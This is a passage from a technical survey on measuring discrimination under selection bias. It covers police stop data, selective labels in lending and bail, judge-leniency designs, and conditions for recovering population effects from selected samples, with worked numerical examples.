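These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Knox and colleagues. Under their assumptions, the correction multiplies the ratio by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened to a white person. Going from 1.29 to 13.6 takes a factor of about 10.5, which would require ρ to be about 0.9. With ρ = 0.32, the corrected ratio would be only 1.9.

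The estimates differ mostly because the 32% figure compares stops within precincts and types of crime, while the 13.6 ratio compares stops with the resident population, without accounting for where officers patrol. If officers met Black people at three times the odds that the census data imply, the ratio would fall from 13.6 to 4.5, so the 13.6 is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Zhao and colleagues call their outside data "crude approximations" and accept that they may have overestimated the effect, though they doubt that this could explain all of it.

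Counting encounters directly would help. Knox and colleagues propose recording a random sample of passing cars with highway cameras, then linking the number plates to police records. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) stresses that mobility data are important for studying New York, where residents of one area often encounter police in another.

### When encounters are biased too

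Knox and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues assume that race is as good as random among comparable encounters. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) relaxes this assumption and the one about stops at the same time. Race would not be as good as random if, for example, officers who use force readily also chose to patrol the blocks where more Black people live. Black people would then experience more force even if every officer treated both races alike.

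Their method first adds the white encounters that biased stops left out of the records. The outcome of each is known because police used no force on people they did not stop. In the policing example, adding 30 such encounters lowers the rate of force against white people from 50% to 12.5% (5 in 40), compared with 20% for Black people. The method then allows the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian to differ by up to a factor of Γ between comparable encounters, and tests whether the remaining gap could arise even if race had no average effect.

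Leavitt and colleagues apply this to New York stops of men aged 17 to 26, comparing stops in the same precinct and, where recorded, the same sector and beat. If stops are unbiased, the evidence of discrimination becomes statistically insignificant at Γ = 1.06. If about a third of the encounters that could lead to a stop would do so only for a minority civilian, the evidence becomes insignificant at Γ = 1.33. Above 1.33, it is insignificant no matter how much bias in stops is assumed.

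Census data limit how large Γ can be in each area, because an officer can choose which blocks to patrol but not who lives there. Applying these limits raises the threshold only to about 1.37, which is the difference between a 50% and a 58% chance that the civilian in an encounter is Black or Hispanic. About 77% of the encounters are in areas mixed enough to allow differences of roughly this size.

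Even past the threshold where the result loses significance, most of the effects compatible with the data are positive, meaning more force against minorities, so the loss of significance is not evidence that police treat people equally. Stop records cannot show whether officers on the same beat really differ this much in whom they meet, and Leavitt and colleagues suggest ethnographic research on patrols to find out.

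## What if outcomes are known only for people an earlier decision let through?

In the police data, analysts knew that officers used no force on people they did not stop. A bank, however, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Data like the bank's have *selective labels*, meaning that the label (the outcome a model should learn to predict) exists only for people who received a particular earlier decision.

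Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail decisions to illustrate the problem. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the defendant is free before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how release can depend on money as well as the judge's opinion, since a judge may set a bail amount and defendants who cannot raise it may stay in jail. Defendants in jail cannot fail to appear, so a database that records "no failure" for them makes the people judges considered most dangerous appear to pose no risk.

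The same difficulty affects any attempt to replace or assist human decision-makers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that the test data come from the system the new tool should improve. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reports that 85% of 14 common fairness datasets have some form of selection bias, a category that includes selective labels.

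### A lending example

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and all 200 applications look the same on paper. In each group, half the applicants are good risks, who repay 90% of the time, and half are poor risks, who repay 50% of the time. Loan officers can tell good risks from poor ones in an interview but write nothing down. They approve everyone in group 1 and only the good risks in group 2.

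| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 100 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 70 | 45 |
| Observed repayment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Rate if the bank approved everyone | 70% | 70% |

Selection and hidden confounding occur together here. The officers' impression of an applicant is a hidden confounder because it reflects something that affects both approval and repayment. Approval also depends on group, so it is a collider, and the repayment data include only approved applicants.

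A model that uses group membership predicts a 90% chance of repayment for every group 2 applicant, which is 20 points too high. The error favours the group that the officers treated more harshly. If the bank approves anyone with a prediction above 80%, it will accept all of group 2 and none of group 1, and group 2's repayment rate will fall to 70%.

A model that leaves out group gives everyone the pooled rate of 115/150, or about 77%. This is 7 points too high for both groups, so the model treats them alike. But on the approved loans it appears to underrate group 2 by 13 points and overrate group 1 by 7, so an auditor who checks it against those loans may conclude that it is biased against group 2.

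The size of the error in a group's observed rate is

(share refused) × (repayment rate of the approved − repayment rate of the refused).

For group 2 this is 0.5 × (90 − 50) = 20 points. If the officers had been prejudiced and had turned away the half of group 2 more likely to repay, the sign would reverse. The bank doesn't know the repayment rate of the people it refused, so it can't determine the sign from its data.

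Some analysts fill in the missing outcomes. Counting every refusal as a default would put group 2's repayment rate at 45%, 25 points below the true rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a more careful version that fills in a bad outcome only for cases that several decision-makers consistently reject. In this example, even that version would mislabel half of the poor risks, who would have repaid.

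### Fairness corrections made on selected data

Selection can make a fairness correction fail even if the earlier decision used only recorded information. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study *equal opportunity*, the requirement that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. A common method gives each group its own cutoff on a risk score, chosen so that these chances match in the training data.

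Suppose each group has 200 people who would repay a loan, 100 with high credit scores and 100 with low ones. The bank approved all 200 in group 1. In group 2, it approved all 100 with high scores but only 25 with low scores. Its records therefore contain 125 group 2 members who repaid, 100 of them with high scores.

The bank now wants to approve 80% of the people who would repay in each group. In its records, it can reach 80% for group 2 by approving only applicants with high scores, since 100/125 = 80%. For group 1, it must approve all applicants with high scores and 60% of those with low scores. This policy passes the fairness test on the bank's records, but among all applicants who would repay, it approves 80% of group 1 and only 50% of group 2, the group that the earlier decision also screened more harshly.

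This error hurts group 2, whereas the error in the lending example helped it. In that example, the unrecorded interviews made the predictions too high. Here every individual's score is correct, but the records contain too few low-scoring people from group 2, so the cutoff is too strict.

Kallus and Zhou give a general formula for the gap in true-positive rates that remains after the correction. For each group, let Δ be the true-positive rate among all applicants minus the rate in the training data, both at the chosen cutoff. The correction makes the training rates equal, so the remaining gap between groups a and b is Δ_a − Δ_b, which is 0 − (−30) = 30 points in the example. They also prove that, under conditions on how far selection shifted each group's scores, the correction hurts the group that received less "benefit of the doubt" in the past.

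They reweight the data. Each approved person counts for 1/p people, where p is the chance of approval for someone with the same record. The 25 low-scoring repayers from group 2 then count for 100, and the bank can see that its policy reaches only half the group. Reweighting requires the applications of refused people or other data on the full population. It also requires approval to be independent of repayment among people with the same record and group.

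The lending example violates that last condition. Every group 2 applicant has the same recorded information and a 50% chance of approval, so each approved applicant counts as two people and the estimated repayment rate is still 90%. Kallus and Zhou mention that borrowers can also cause a violation by taking an offer elsewhere, if the availability of such offers is related to creditworthiness.

They apply the method to New York's stop-and-frisk records, training a model to predict whether someone suspected of having an illegal weapon has none. They then adjust it so that a police search policy would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. After reweighting to match the city's residents by race and precinct, the rates are:

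| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the stop records | In the city, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each race and precinct, people whom police never stopped resemble those they did stop on everything else in the model, including 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. The figures show that error rates can be equal in the records and unequal elsewhere, but they are poor estimates of the actual rates.

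### Risk under which decision?

In lending, refusal hides the outcome, but in other settings everyone has an outcome and the earlier decision changed it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) considers hotlines for reports of child abuse. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation, and the data show whether someone reports the family again within six months. The worker needs to know the risk of another report if nobody investigates.

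Suppose 100 families have the same record, and each has a 60% risk of another report without an investigation and a 10% risk with one. If workers investigated 80 of them, the observed rate of new reports is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. A model trained on these outcomes would give the families a low risk score, which would count against the investigations that were protecting the children.

Coston and colleagues instead train a model on the families that workers did not investigate, to predict Y⁰, the outcome without an investigation. Testing such a model only on those families can mislead, because investigated families differ from them. So for each family they combine two estimates. Let m be the predicted risk without an investigation and π the estimated chance of one. An investigated family contributes m. A family that workers did not investigate contributes

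m + (Y − m) / (1 − π).

This standard technique is called *doubly robust* estimation because its average is right if either m or π is right. Suppose the model wrongly sets m at 40% for the 100 families, but the 80% value for π is correct. Of the 20 families without an investigation, 12 had another report, but the model predicted only 8. The correction adds (12 − 8) / 0.2 = 20 cases, which raises the estimate from 40% to the true 60%.

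The choice of outcome also affects fairness metrics. Suppose each of two groups has 40 families who would be reported again without an investigation, and a tool flags 30 of them in each group. In group 2, workers investigate 20 of the flagged families and prevent the reports. Group 2 then has only 20 observed reports, and the tool flagged 10 of those families. The tool's apparent true-positive rate is 50% in group 2, compared with 75% in group 1. Raising group 2's apparent rate to 75% would mean flagging 5 more of its high-risk families. This correction would create a gap where none existed, because the tool would then flag 35 of 40 in group 2 and 30 of 40 in group 1.

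Coston and colleagues prove that the standard and counterfactual versions of a fairness metric agree only under strong conditions. In their experiments, methods that equalise a standard metric sometimes increased the imbalance in its counterfactual version. The theoretical result holds even with hidden confounders, but their method for training and testing a model assumes that, among cases with the same record, the decision is independent of Y⁰. They say this assumption can't be tested but defend it for child welfare, where the data include most of the information call workers use.

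"Counterfactual" here refers to a different decision, not a different race. They reject counterfactual fairness for this purpose, partly because it would require either a complete causal model or ignoring important predictors such as a family's history. They also argue that basing decisions on a counterfactual race could further harm the protected groups. Their criteria therefore don't guarantee counterfactual fairness, and neither do the other methods in this section.

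### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

If several judges hear similar cases but release different shares of defendants, we can observe outcomes for some defendants whom the lenient judges released but stricter ones would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these outcomes to compare an algorithm with human judges, in a procedure they call *contraction*.

In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 100 comparable cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. To test the algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and treats as detained the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to appear, the algorithm's 80 releases include 12 failures, compared with the strict judge's 15.

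The analyst doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done, because the algorithm only removes people whose outcomes are known. So the comparison works even if judges rely on information nobody recorded. But the analyst can't test the algorithm at a release rate above the most lenient judge's. The comparison also credits the algorithm with the 10 detentions that the lenient judge made, perhaps using information the algorithm lacks.

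Lakkaraju and colleagues apply contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, they show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. That paper calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether an outcome is seen but not the outcome itself. Contraction measures overall failures, and Kallus and Zhou point out that Lakkaraju and colleagues don't consider whether the resulting policy is fair.

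### Measuring discrimination by bail judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use the same variation between judges to measure discrimination. They compare the rates at which judges release white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released. They average the gaps in release rates for defendants who would and would not commit such misconduct, weighting each gap by the size of its group. This measure follows the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects rather than intent.

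Nobody knows a detained person's misconduct potential, but the method needs only its average in each group. In the lending example, repayment takes the place of misconduct. Suppose an analyst knows that 70% of the 100 applicants in group 2 would repay. The officers approved 45 of the 70 who would repay (64%) and 5 of the 30 who would default (17%). In group 1 both rates are 100%. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 83 = 50 points, all of it discrimination between equally risky people.

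The analyst uses lenient officers to find the 70%. Suppose applications reach officers at random, and all officers approve the good risks in group 2 but differ in how many poor risks they approve.

| Share of group 2 approved | Repayment rate among those approved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 70% |

If one officer approved everyone, the analyst could read the answer from that officer's results. Otherwise, the analyst has to extrapolate. A straight line through the officers who approve 80% and 90% of applicants gives 69.4% at full approval, which is nearly right. A line through those who approve 50% and 60% gives 56.7%, which is too low. The method therefore depends on having some very lenient decision-makers.

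Arnold and colleagues study 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City bail judges between 2008 and 2013. A rotating schedule assigns judges to court shifts, so the assignment of judges is close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The gap is 6.8 points among cases from the same court and period.

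Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone, they estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Part of the release gap therefore reflects a difference in risk. The other 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap, remain between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Their other two main estimates, which fit the curve differently, are both 5.4 points. By the lowest estimate, 87% of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same potential.

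The result holds even with fairly large errors in the extrapolation. If the white figure is right, the Black figure would have to be 51.6% rather than 43.6% for the disparate impact to be zero. That is close to the maximum of 53.6%, the figure if every detained Black defendant would have offended. The analyst can also calculate bounds from lenient judges alone, without extrapolating. At a release rate of 80% the disparate impact lies between 2 and 9 points, and at 90% it lies between 4 and 7.

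Controlling for criminal history and the type of charge would lower the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues regard this as included variable bias, because judges may disadvantage Black defendants through those characteristics.

The study still assumes that each judge affects misconduct only through the release decision. It also takes misconduct potential as given. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a released Black defendant is more likely to be arrested again for the same behaviour, and the method counts this as higher risk. Extra policing would make the risk gap look larger than the gap in behaviour, so 4.2 points may understate how differently judges treat people who would behave alike.

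### Building an algorithm from the same data

The same researchers extend this approach from judges to risk scores in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024). They define algorithmic discrimination as a difference in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

In a linear model, each input contributes to this difference separately. Suppose that, among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the share with a prior felony conviction is 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, perhaps because of past discrimination by police. If the algorithm adds 8 points to the risk score for a prior felony, this input adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points to the difference. The total discrimination is the sum of these products over all the inputs.

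The formula implies that the analyst can remove the average gap by regressing each input on race and misconduct potential, then subtracting the part due to race. In the example, this means subtracting 0.1 from the felony variable for every Black defendant. Any linear model built on the adjusted inputs has an average gap of zero. The regressions depend on detained defendants' misconduct potential only through a few averages and correlations, which the analyst can estimate by extrapolating across judges as before.

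In the New York data, a conventional algorithm with 12 inputs, none of them race, scores Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted algorithm removes this gap and reduces the mean squared error by 12.1%, a combination that Arnold and colleagues describe as rare.

Correcting only for selection reduces the error by about 12.5% but barely changes the gap between the groups. Adjusting the inputs removes the gap but slightly reduces accuracy. Making this adjustment using only released defendants, with no correction for selection, left a small and statistically insignificant amount of discrimination, so selection mattered mainly for accuracy in this dataset. It can matter more for fairness elsewhere, as in the lending example, where selection alone creates a 20-point gap. The accuracy gain is an estimate that relies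 on the extrapolation, because nobody observes the errors for detained defendants.

The adjusted algorithm has to use race to correct the inputs. Arnold and colleagues say its legal standing is unclear because it reduces the risk of liability for disparate impact but may create liability for disparate treatment.

### When there are no lenient decision-makers

Without comparable decision-makers, hidden information usually means the data can only narrow the answer to a range. In the lending example, anywhere from none to all of the refused group 2 applicants might have repaid, so group 2's repayment rate is between 45% and 95%. Group 1's rate of 70% falls within that range, so the data can't show which group is more likely to repay.

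Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded information could matter, and develop machine learning estimators for the resulting bounds. For instance, a bank might assume that refused applicants would repay no more often than approved applicants with the same record, and at most 40 percentage points less often. Group 2's repayment rate then lies between 70% and 90%. The bank can rule out that group 2 is the worse risk, but not that the two groups are equally risky. The bank has to base the 40-point limit on information from outside the data.

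*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the best trade-offs an algorithm can achieve between fairness and accuracy. If judges see information that the algorithm lacks, the data give only bounds on these trade-offs. The data determine the trade-offs exactly if the missing outcomes depend only on recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of release.

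A bank or agency that needs a single score can instead prepare for the worst case. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, study scores used to allocate scarce housing. The score should estimate a person's risk without housing, but the data include that outcome only for people who didn't receive it. If caseworkers gave housing to people because of troubles they mentioned in conversation but that were never recorded, the people left in the data were better off than their files suggest. A standard model then underestimates the risk of the people caseworkers were trying to reach.

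Reweighting would correct this if anyone knew each person's true chance of receiving no help. Edmonds and colleagues let that chance vary within limits. If the chance estimated from the file is 50% and the hidden information can change the odds by up to a factor of 3, the true chance is between 25% and 75%, and the person counts as between 1.3 and 4 people. The method picks the score that performs best under the least favourable weights. These weights must reproduce the recorded characteristics of the whole population. The method also assumes that caseworkers' extra information improved their decisions on average.

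They test it on 15 public datasets in which they know every outcome and add the hidden confounding themselves. With the strongest confounding, their method's average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual risk) is 0.167, which is 29% lower than the 0.235 for a doubly robust method that ignores hidden confounders. But even their score is then barely better than predicting a 50% risk for everyone. With no confounding, the method's caution makes calibration worse, with an error of at least 0.074, compared with 0.061 for ordinary reweighting. None of the three performance measures compares groups, so the results don't show whether the scores are fairer.

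### What each method needs

Only some of these methods allow the earlier decision-makers to have used unrecorded information, and each of those needs something else in exchange.

| Method | Unrecorded information allowed? | Particular requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Kallus and Zhou | No | Data on refused people or on the full population |
| Coston and colleagues | No | Some cases of every kind under the baseline decision, such as no investigation |
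| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Yes | Comparable caseloads, and a judge more lenient than the release rate being tested |
| Arnold and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Nearly random assignment, and judges lenient enough to extrapolate from |
| Arnold and colleagues (2024) | Yes | The same, plus permission to use race in the algorithm |
| Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy | Up to a limit | A justified limit on its influence |
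| Edmonds and colleagues | Up to a limit | The same, plus a belief about whether past decision-makers used the information well |

A bank that approves loans with a single automated rule has no lenient and strict officers to compare. It could instead run a version of the ideal experiment that Arnold and colleagues describe, in which randomly chosen people receive the decision that reveals their outcome. In the lending example, the bank could approve 10 of the 50 refused group 2 applicants at random. On average, 5 would repay, which gives a repayment rate of 50% for the refused applicants and the correct 70% for the whole group. Ten loans would give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the group's rate, and the bank would have to accept about five defaults.

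## When can the full population's answer be recovered from a selected sample?

Lending to randomly chosen refused applicants provides the data that selection left out. Sometimes an analyst does not need this experiment, because they can calculate the full population's answer from the selected data, either alone or combined with a few population statistics.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, call a quantity *recoverable* if the causal graph and the selected data determine it uniquely. Their main theorem concerns the distribution of an outcome Y given some variables X, which may include the protected attribute A. Without further data or assumptions, P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if the graph implies

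Y ⊥ S | X.

P(Y | X) can be recovered if, among people with the same X, those in the data have the same distribution of outcomes as those left out. It then equals P(Y | X, S = 1), which the analyst can see. When the graph does not imply that these distributions match, no method recovers P(Y | X), however large the sample.

A bank that approves loans using only recorded credit scores and group membership can recover the repayment rate for each score and group from its approved loans, because approval is unrelated to repayment among people with the same score and group. It can't recover a group's overall repayment rate in the same way, because the score affects both approval and repayment.

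### Why selection on the outcome usually defeats recovery

Suppose 50% of borrowers repay, and a credit bureau keeps 90% of the files on repaid loans but only 30% of the files on defaults. Of 100 loans, it keeps 45 repaid ones and 15 defaults, so 75% of the loans in its data were repaid. If instead 75% of borrowers repay and the bureau keeps a random 60% of all files, the data look the same. Bareinboim and colleagues prove their impossibility result by constructing pairs of cases like these, in which different populations produce identical sample data.

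An unrecorded cause of both selection and the outcome is just as damaging. The loan officers' interviews and the police officer's suspicion, discussed above, are examples.

Some comparisons between groups remain correct even when selection depends on the outcome. Suppose 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay, and the data include every default but only half of each group's repaid loans. The observed repayment rates are 67% and 43%, both too low. But the odds of repayment are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in the population, and 2 to 1 and 0.75 to 1 in the data. In both the population and the data, the odds in group 0 are 2.67 times those in group 1, so the observed *odds ratio* is correct.

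If the analyst also knows from another source that 70% of all borrowers repay, they can recover each group's actual repayment rate. Selection depends only on repayment, so the sample has the correct group shares among repayers (4/7 from group 0) and among defaulters (1/3 from group 0). Of 100 borrowers, 70 repay, including 40 from group 0, and 30 default, including 10 from group 0. Group 0's repayment rate is therefore 40/50, or 80%. Neither method works in general if A also affects selection, as it often does in fairness data.

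Stronger assumptions about the equations can also make recovery possible. James Heckman's two-step correction removes selection bias by assuming a linear model with normally distributed noise. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) applies the theorem to a model of women's labour supply and concludes that the selection bias in that model cannot be corrected without functional-form assumptions of this kind.

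### Reweighting the strata

Outside data are most useful when selection depends on something the analyst can measure in the population. Suppose researchers send job applications to employers and randomise whether the name suggests a white or a Black applicant. They find the vacancies on an online job board that large employers use more than small ones do. The effect below is how much a white-sounding name increases the probability of a callback.

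| | Effect | Share of sample | Share of all vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employers | 0.10 | 80% | 50% |
| Small employers | 0.30 | 20% | 50% |
| **Average effect** | | **0.14** | **0.20** |

The sample average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. Using the population's shares instead gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The experiment has no confounding because the researchers assigned the names, but its average is wrong for the labour market as a whole. He, Wang and Li (2025) make the same point in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, with a simulated drug trial that enrols 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. They also correct the average by weighting each stratum's result by its share of the population.

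The correction requires that employers on the job board respond to names the same way as employers of the same size that are not on it. If the small employers that discriminate most hire through acquaintances instead, both the 0.30 and the 0.20 are too low.

Without randomisation, the strata have to deal with confounding as well. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018), in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, give the exact graphical conditions under which adjustment works. In the simplest case with outside data, the formula is

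P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) · P(z),

where do(x) means an intervention that sets X to x. The first factor comes from the selected sample and the second from outside it. The variables Z must block every non-causal path between X and Y, and together with X they must make Y independent of selection.

The analyst doesn't always need population data on every variable in Z. In one example from Correa and colleagues, a genetic condition affects both whether patients take a drug and whether they recover. Patients with severe headaches, which are related to the condition, are more likely to go to hospital and so enter the data. The analyst needs genetic tests for the hospital patients only. For the whole population, it is enough to know how common severe headaches are:

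P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{g,h} P(y | x, g, h, S = 1) · P(g | h, S = 1) · P(h),

where g is the genetic condition and h is headache. This matters in practice because a census may record age and region but not test scores.

An equivalent method weights individuals. In the job example, each application to a small employer gets a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and each one to a large employer gets 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. In an observational study, the analyst also divides each person's weight by the estimated probability of their observed value of X, given Z. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) uses regression instead of weighting to handle confounding and selection together.

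Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, warn that methods developed for selection bias or confounding alone do not directly apply in some cases where both are present. Bareinboim and colleagues also show a graph in which adjustment with outside data fails but adjustment using the sample's own mix of strata succeeds, so failing one adjustment criterion doesn't prove that a causal effect is unrecoverable.

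### When A affects the strata

The job example works because a name on an application does not change the employer's size. Suppose instead that A affects whether people get a degree. In group 0, 60% have a degree, compared with 20% in group 1. In both groups, 90% of people with a degree repay their loans, as do 60% of people without one. The overall repayment rate is then 78% in group 0 and 66% in group 1. If nothing confounds the relationship, being in group 1 rather than group 0 lowers repayment by 12 percentage points through education.

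If the analyst compares people with the same education and averages over the population's overall mix of education levels, the estimated effect is zero because of the included variable bias described earlier. To recover the total disparity, the analyst needs the share of people with a degree in each group, because the correct formula uses P(z | a) in place of P(z).

The direct effect in the standard fairness model can be recovered in a similar way. If selection depends only on A, the confounders and the mediators, the selected sample gives the right comparisons between members of the two groups who have the same confounder and mediator values. The analyst also needs the population mix of confounders and mediators in group 0 from another source, and the model's assumption of no hidden confounding must still hold.

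### Recovery by assuming a family of distributions

Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) address the case where selection depends on the outcome and no outside data exist. In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, they replace assumptions about the graph with assumptions about the shapes of the distributions. They prove that the average effect in the full population is identifiable if and only if any two allowed models with different average effects also produce different selected data. Because this condition nearly restates the definition of identifiability, the results showing which families of distributions satisfy it are more useful.

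One result covers selection with a sharp boundary, such as a dataset that leaves out everyone with an outcome below some cutoff. If the outcome has a normal distribution, the shape of the visible part of the bell curve determines the rest. The same is true of other densities whose logarithm is a polynomial.

Another result covers selection without a sharp boundary, where everyone's chance of entering the data exceeds some minimum. The effect is then identifiable if the distributions are normal, Laplace, Pareto or log-normal. For example, two normal densities with different means differ by a factor that grows without limit in the tails. Selection can change a density only by a limited factor, so it cannot make the two look the same far enough into the tails.

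A made-up example shows how far out that may be. Let outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and let the mean be 0 in one candidate population and 0.2 in another. The ratio of the two densities changes by a factor of about 1.22 per standard deviation. If the chance of selection can vary between 10% and 100%, selection favouring high outcomes in one population and low outcomes in the other can hide a change in this ratio of up to a factor of 100. The ratio changes by more than that only over a range of more than 23 standard deviations, but even a million observations typically span only about 10. The two populations are therefore distinguishable in theory but may not be in any real dataset. Qiu and colleagues' estimators penalise strong selection, which helps them produce a single answer but does not ensure that it is right.

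In simulations with about 3,000 people left after selection, these estimators gave estimates much closer to the truth than weighting that ignored selection did. Qiu and colleagues also took diabetes status and body-mass index from All of Us, a large US health database, and simulated an outcome so they would know the true effect. Their method greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it, even though they had generated the outcome to meet their assumptions.

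The result also assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes in the full population, given the recorded covariates. That assumption is hard to defend when the "treatment" is a person's race from birth, for the reasons given earlier. The named families describe continuous outcomes, such as wages, but many fairness audits concern yes-or-no outcomes, such as repayment or release.

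Even when the method succeeds, it recovers only an average effect, not the individual counterfactuals that counterfactual fairness requires. Those remain ambiguous even without selection, as the sign-flipping equation showed.

### What past decisions leave recoverable

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) apply this theory in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* to data in which a past decision determines whether a person's record is included at all. They represent the decision as a variable in the graph and check which distributions fairness algorithms can still learn.

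If an automated system made the decisions using only the recorded features X and A, the selected sample is enough to recover P(Y | X, A), the chance of a good outcome given the features and A. But it isn't enough to recover the distribution of features among all applicants, because the features determine whose record is missing. If A also affects the outcome directly, a model that omits A will generally be wrong too, because the selected data contain the wrong mix of groups at each value of X.

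Human decisions are harder to handle. A judge may notice whether a defendant's family came to court, which the data do not record. P(Y | X, A) is still recoverable if family support affects reoffending only through recorded features, but not otherwise. The same is true when the judge is given an algorithm's recommendation.

Even in the automated case, a group fairness requirement cannot be guaranteed without the full population's distribution of features. The earlier example of credit-score cutoffs showed this for equal opportunity, and the same problem affects demographic parity and equalised odds.

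Goel and colleagues tested fairness methods on the Adult and COMPAS data by deleting training records that a simple classifier scored below a cutoff, while leaving the test data complete. On COMPAS, one method produced a gap of 2 percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions in the filtered training data, but a gap of 27 points in the opposite direction in the complete test data. For another method, the gap in true-positive rates on the same test data was 23 points after training on filtered data and 1 point after training on complete data. The second comparison is stronger evidence of the filter's effect, because ordinary differences between training and test data cannot explain it. However, the filter was artificial, so these results do not measure how large the problem is in real lending or sentencing.

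One solution is to avoid relying on distributions that past data cannot supply. For hiring in several rounds, Goel and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns only the chance of success given the features seen so far. It takes the mix of candidates from the current applicant pool, so it enforces fairness on the people being judged. On three datasets, the people it selected were about as likely to succeed as those chosen by an algorithm given the full distribution of features. The method requires that past decisions depended only on recorded features. If they also depended on unrecorded ones, the leniency-based methods described earlier may help.

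### When group metrics carry over

Like the recovery theorem, the results of Pfohl and colleagues described earlier, on when a model's scores stay accurate in the full population, require the outcome to be independent of selection given the model's inputs.

Selection rates from their simulation illustrate what happens otherwise. When selection depends only on the outcome, the data include 80% of people with a positive outcome and 40% of the others. When selection also depends on group, the data include 50% of people with a positive outcome in group 0, 25% of those in group 1, and 80% of people without a positive outcome. These rates imply the following for a model that uses both A and the features.

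| Selection depends on | True risk at a score of 50%, group 0 | True risk at a score of 50%, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome only | 33% | 33% |
| Outcome and group | 62% | 76% |

For example, a score of 50% means even odds among the selected people. In group 1, people with a positive outcome had a 25% chance of entering the data, compared with 80% for people with a negative outcome, so the true odds of a positive outcome are 80/25 = 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. On the selected data, the model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups in all three rows.

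If selection depends only on the outcome, ranking people by their scores would still treat the groups alike, but a decision-maker who used a fixed 50% cutoff would misjudge everyone's risk. If selection also depends on group, even the ranking is unfair, because it places people from group 1 below people from group 0 who have lower risks.

Equalised odds carries over less often. Pfohl and colleagues find that the graph guarantees it in the full population only when the outcome produces the features in the same way in every group, the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, and the model leaves out A. They also require that selection not depend on A, but this restriction looks unnecessary. Selection affects which function of the features the model learns, but under the other conditions any such function has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. An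 audit of the selected data could still show a gap between groups.

All these guarantees apply to the best possible model with unlimited data. A badly fitted model may fail even when the graph is favourable, and the metric may still hold without a guarantee.

### Which population should the claim concern?

Recovery requires choosing which effect to estimate. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the effect in the full population from the effect among selected people, and note that either may be the right one. A government planning a city-wide health programme needs the effect in the full population, while a doctor who treats only cancer patients may need the effect among those patients. Fairness claims involve a similar choice of population.

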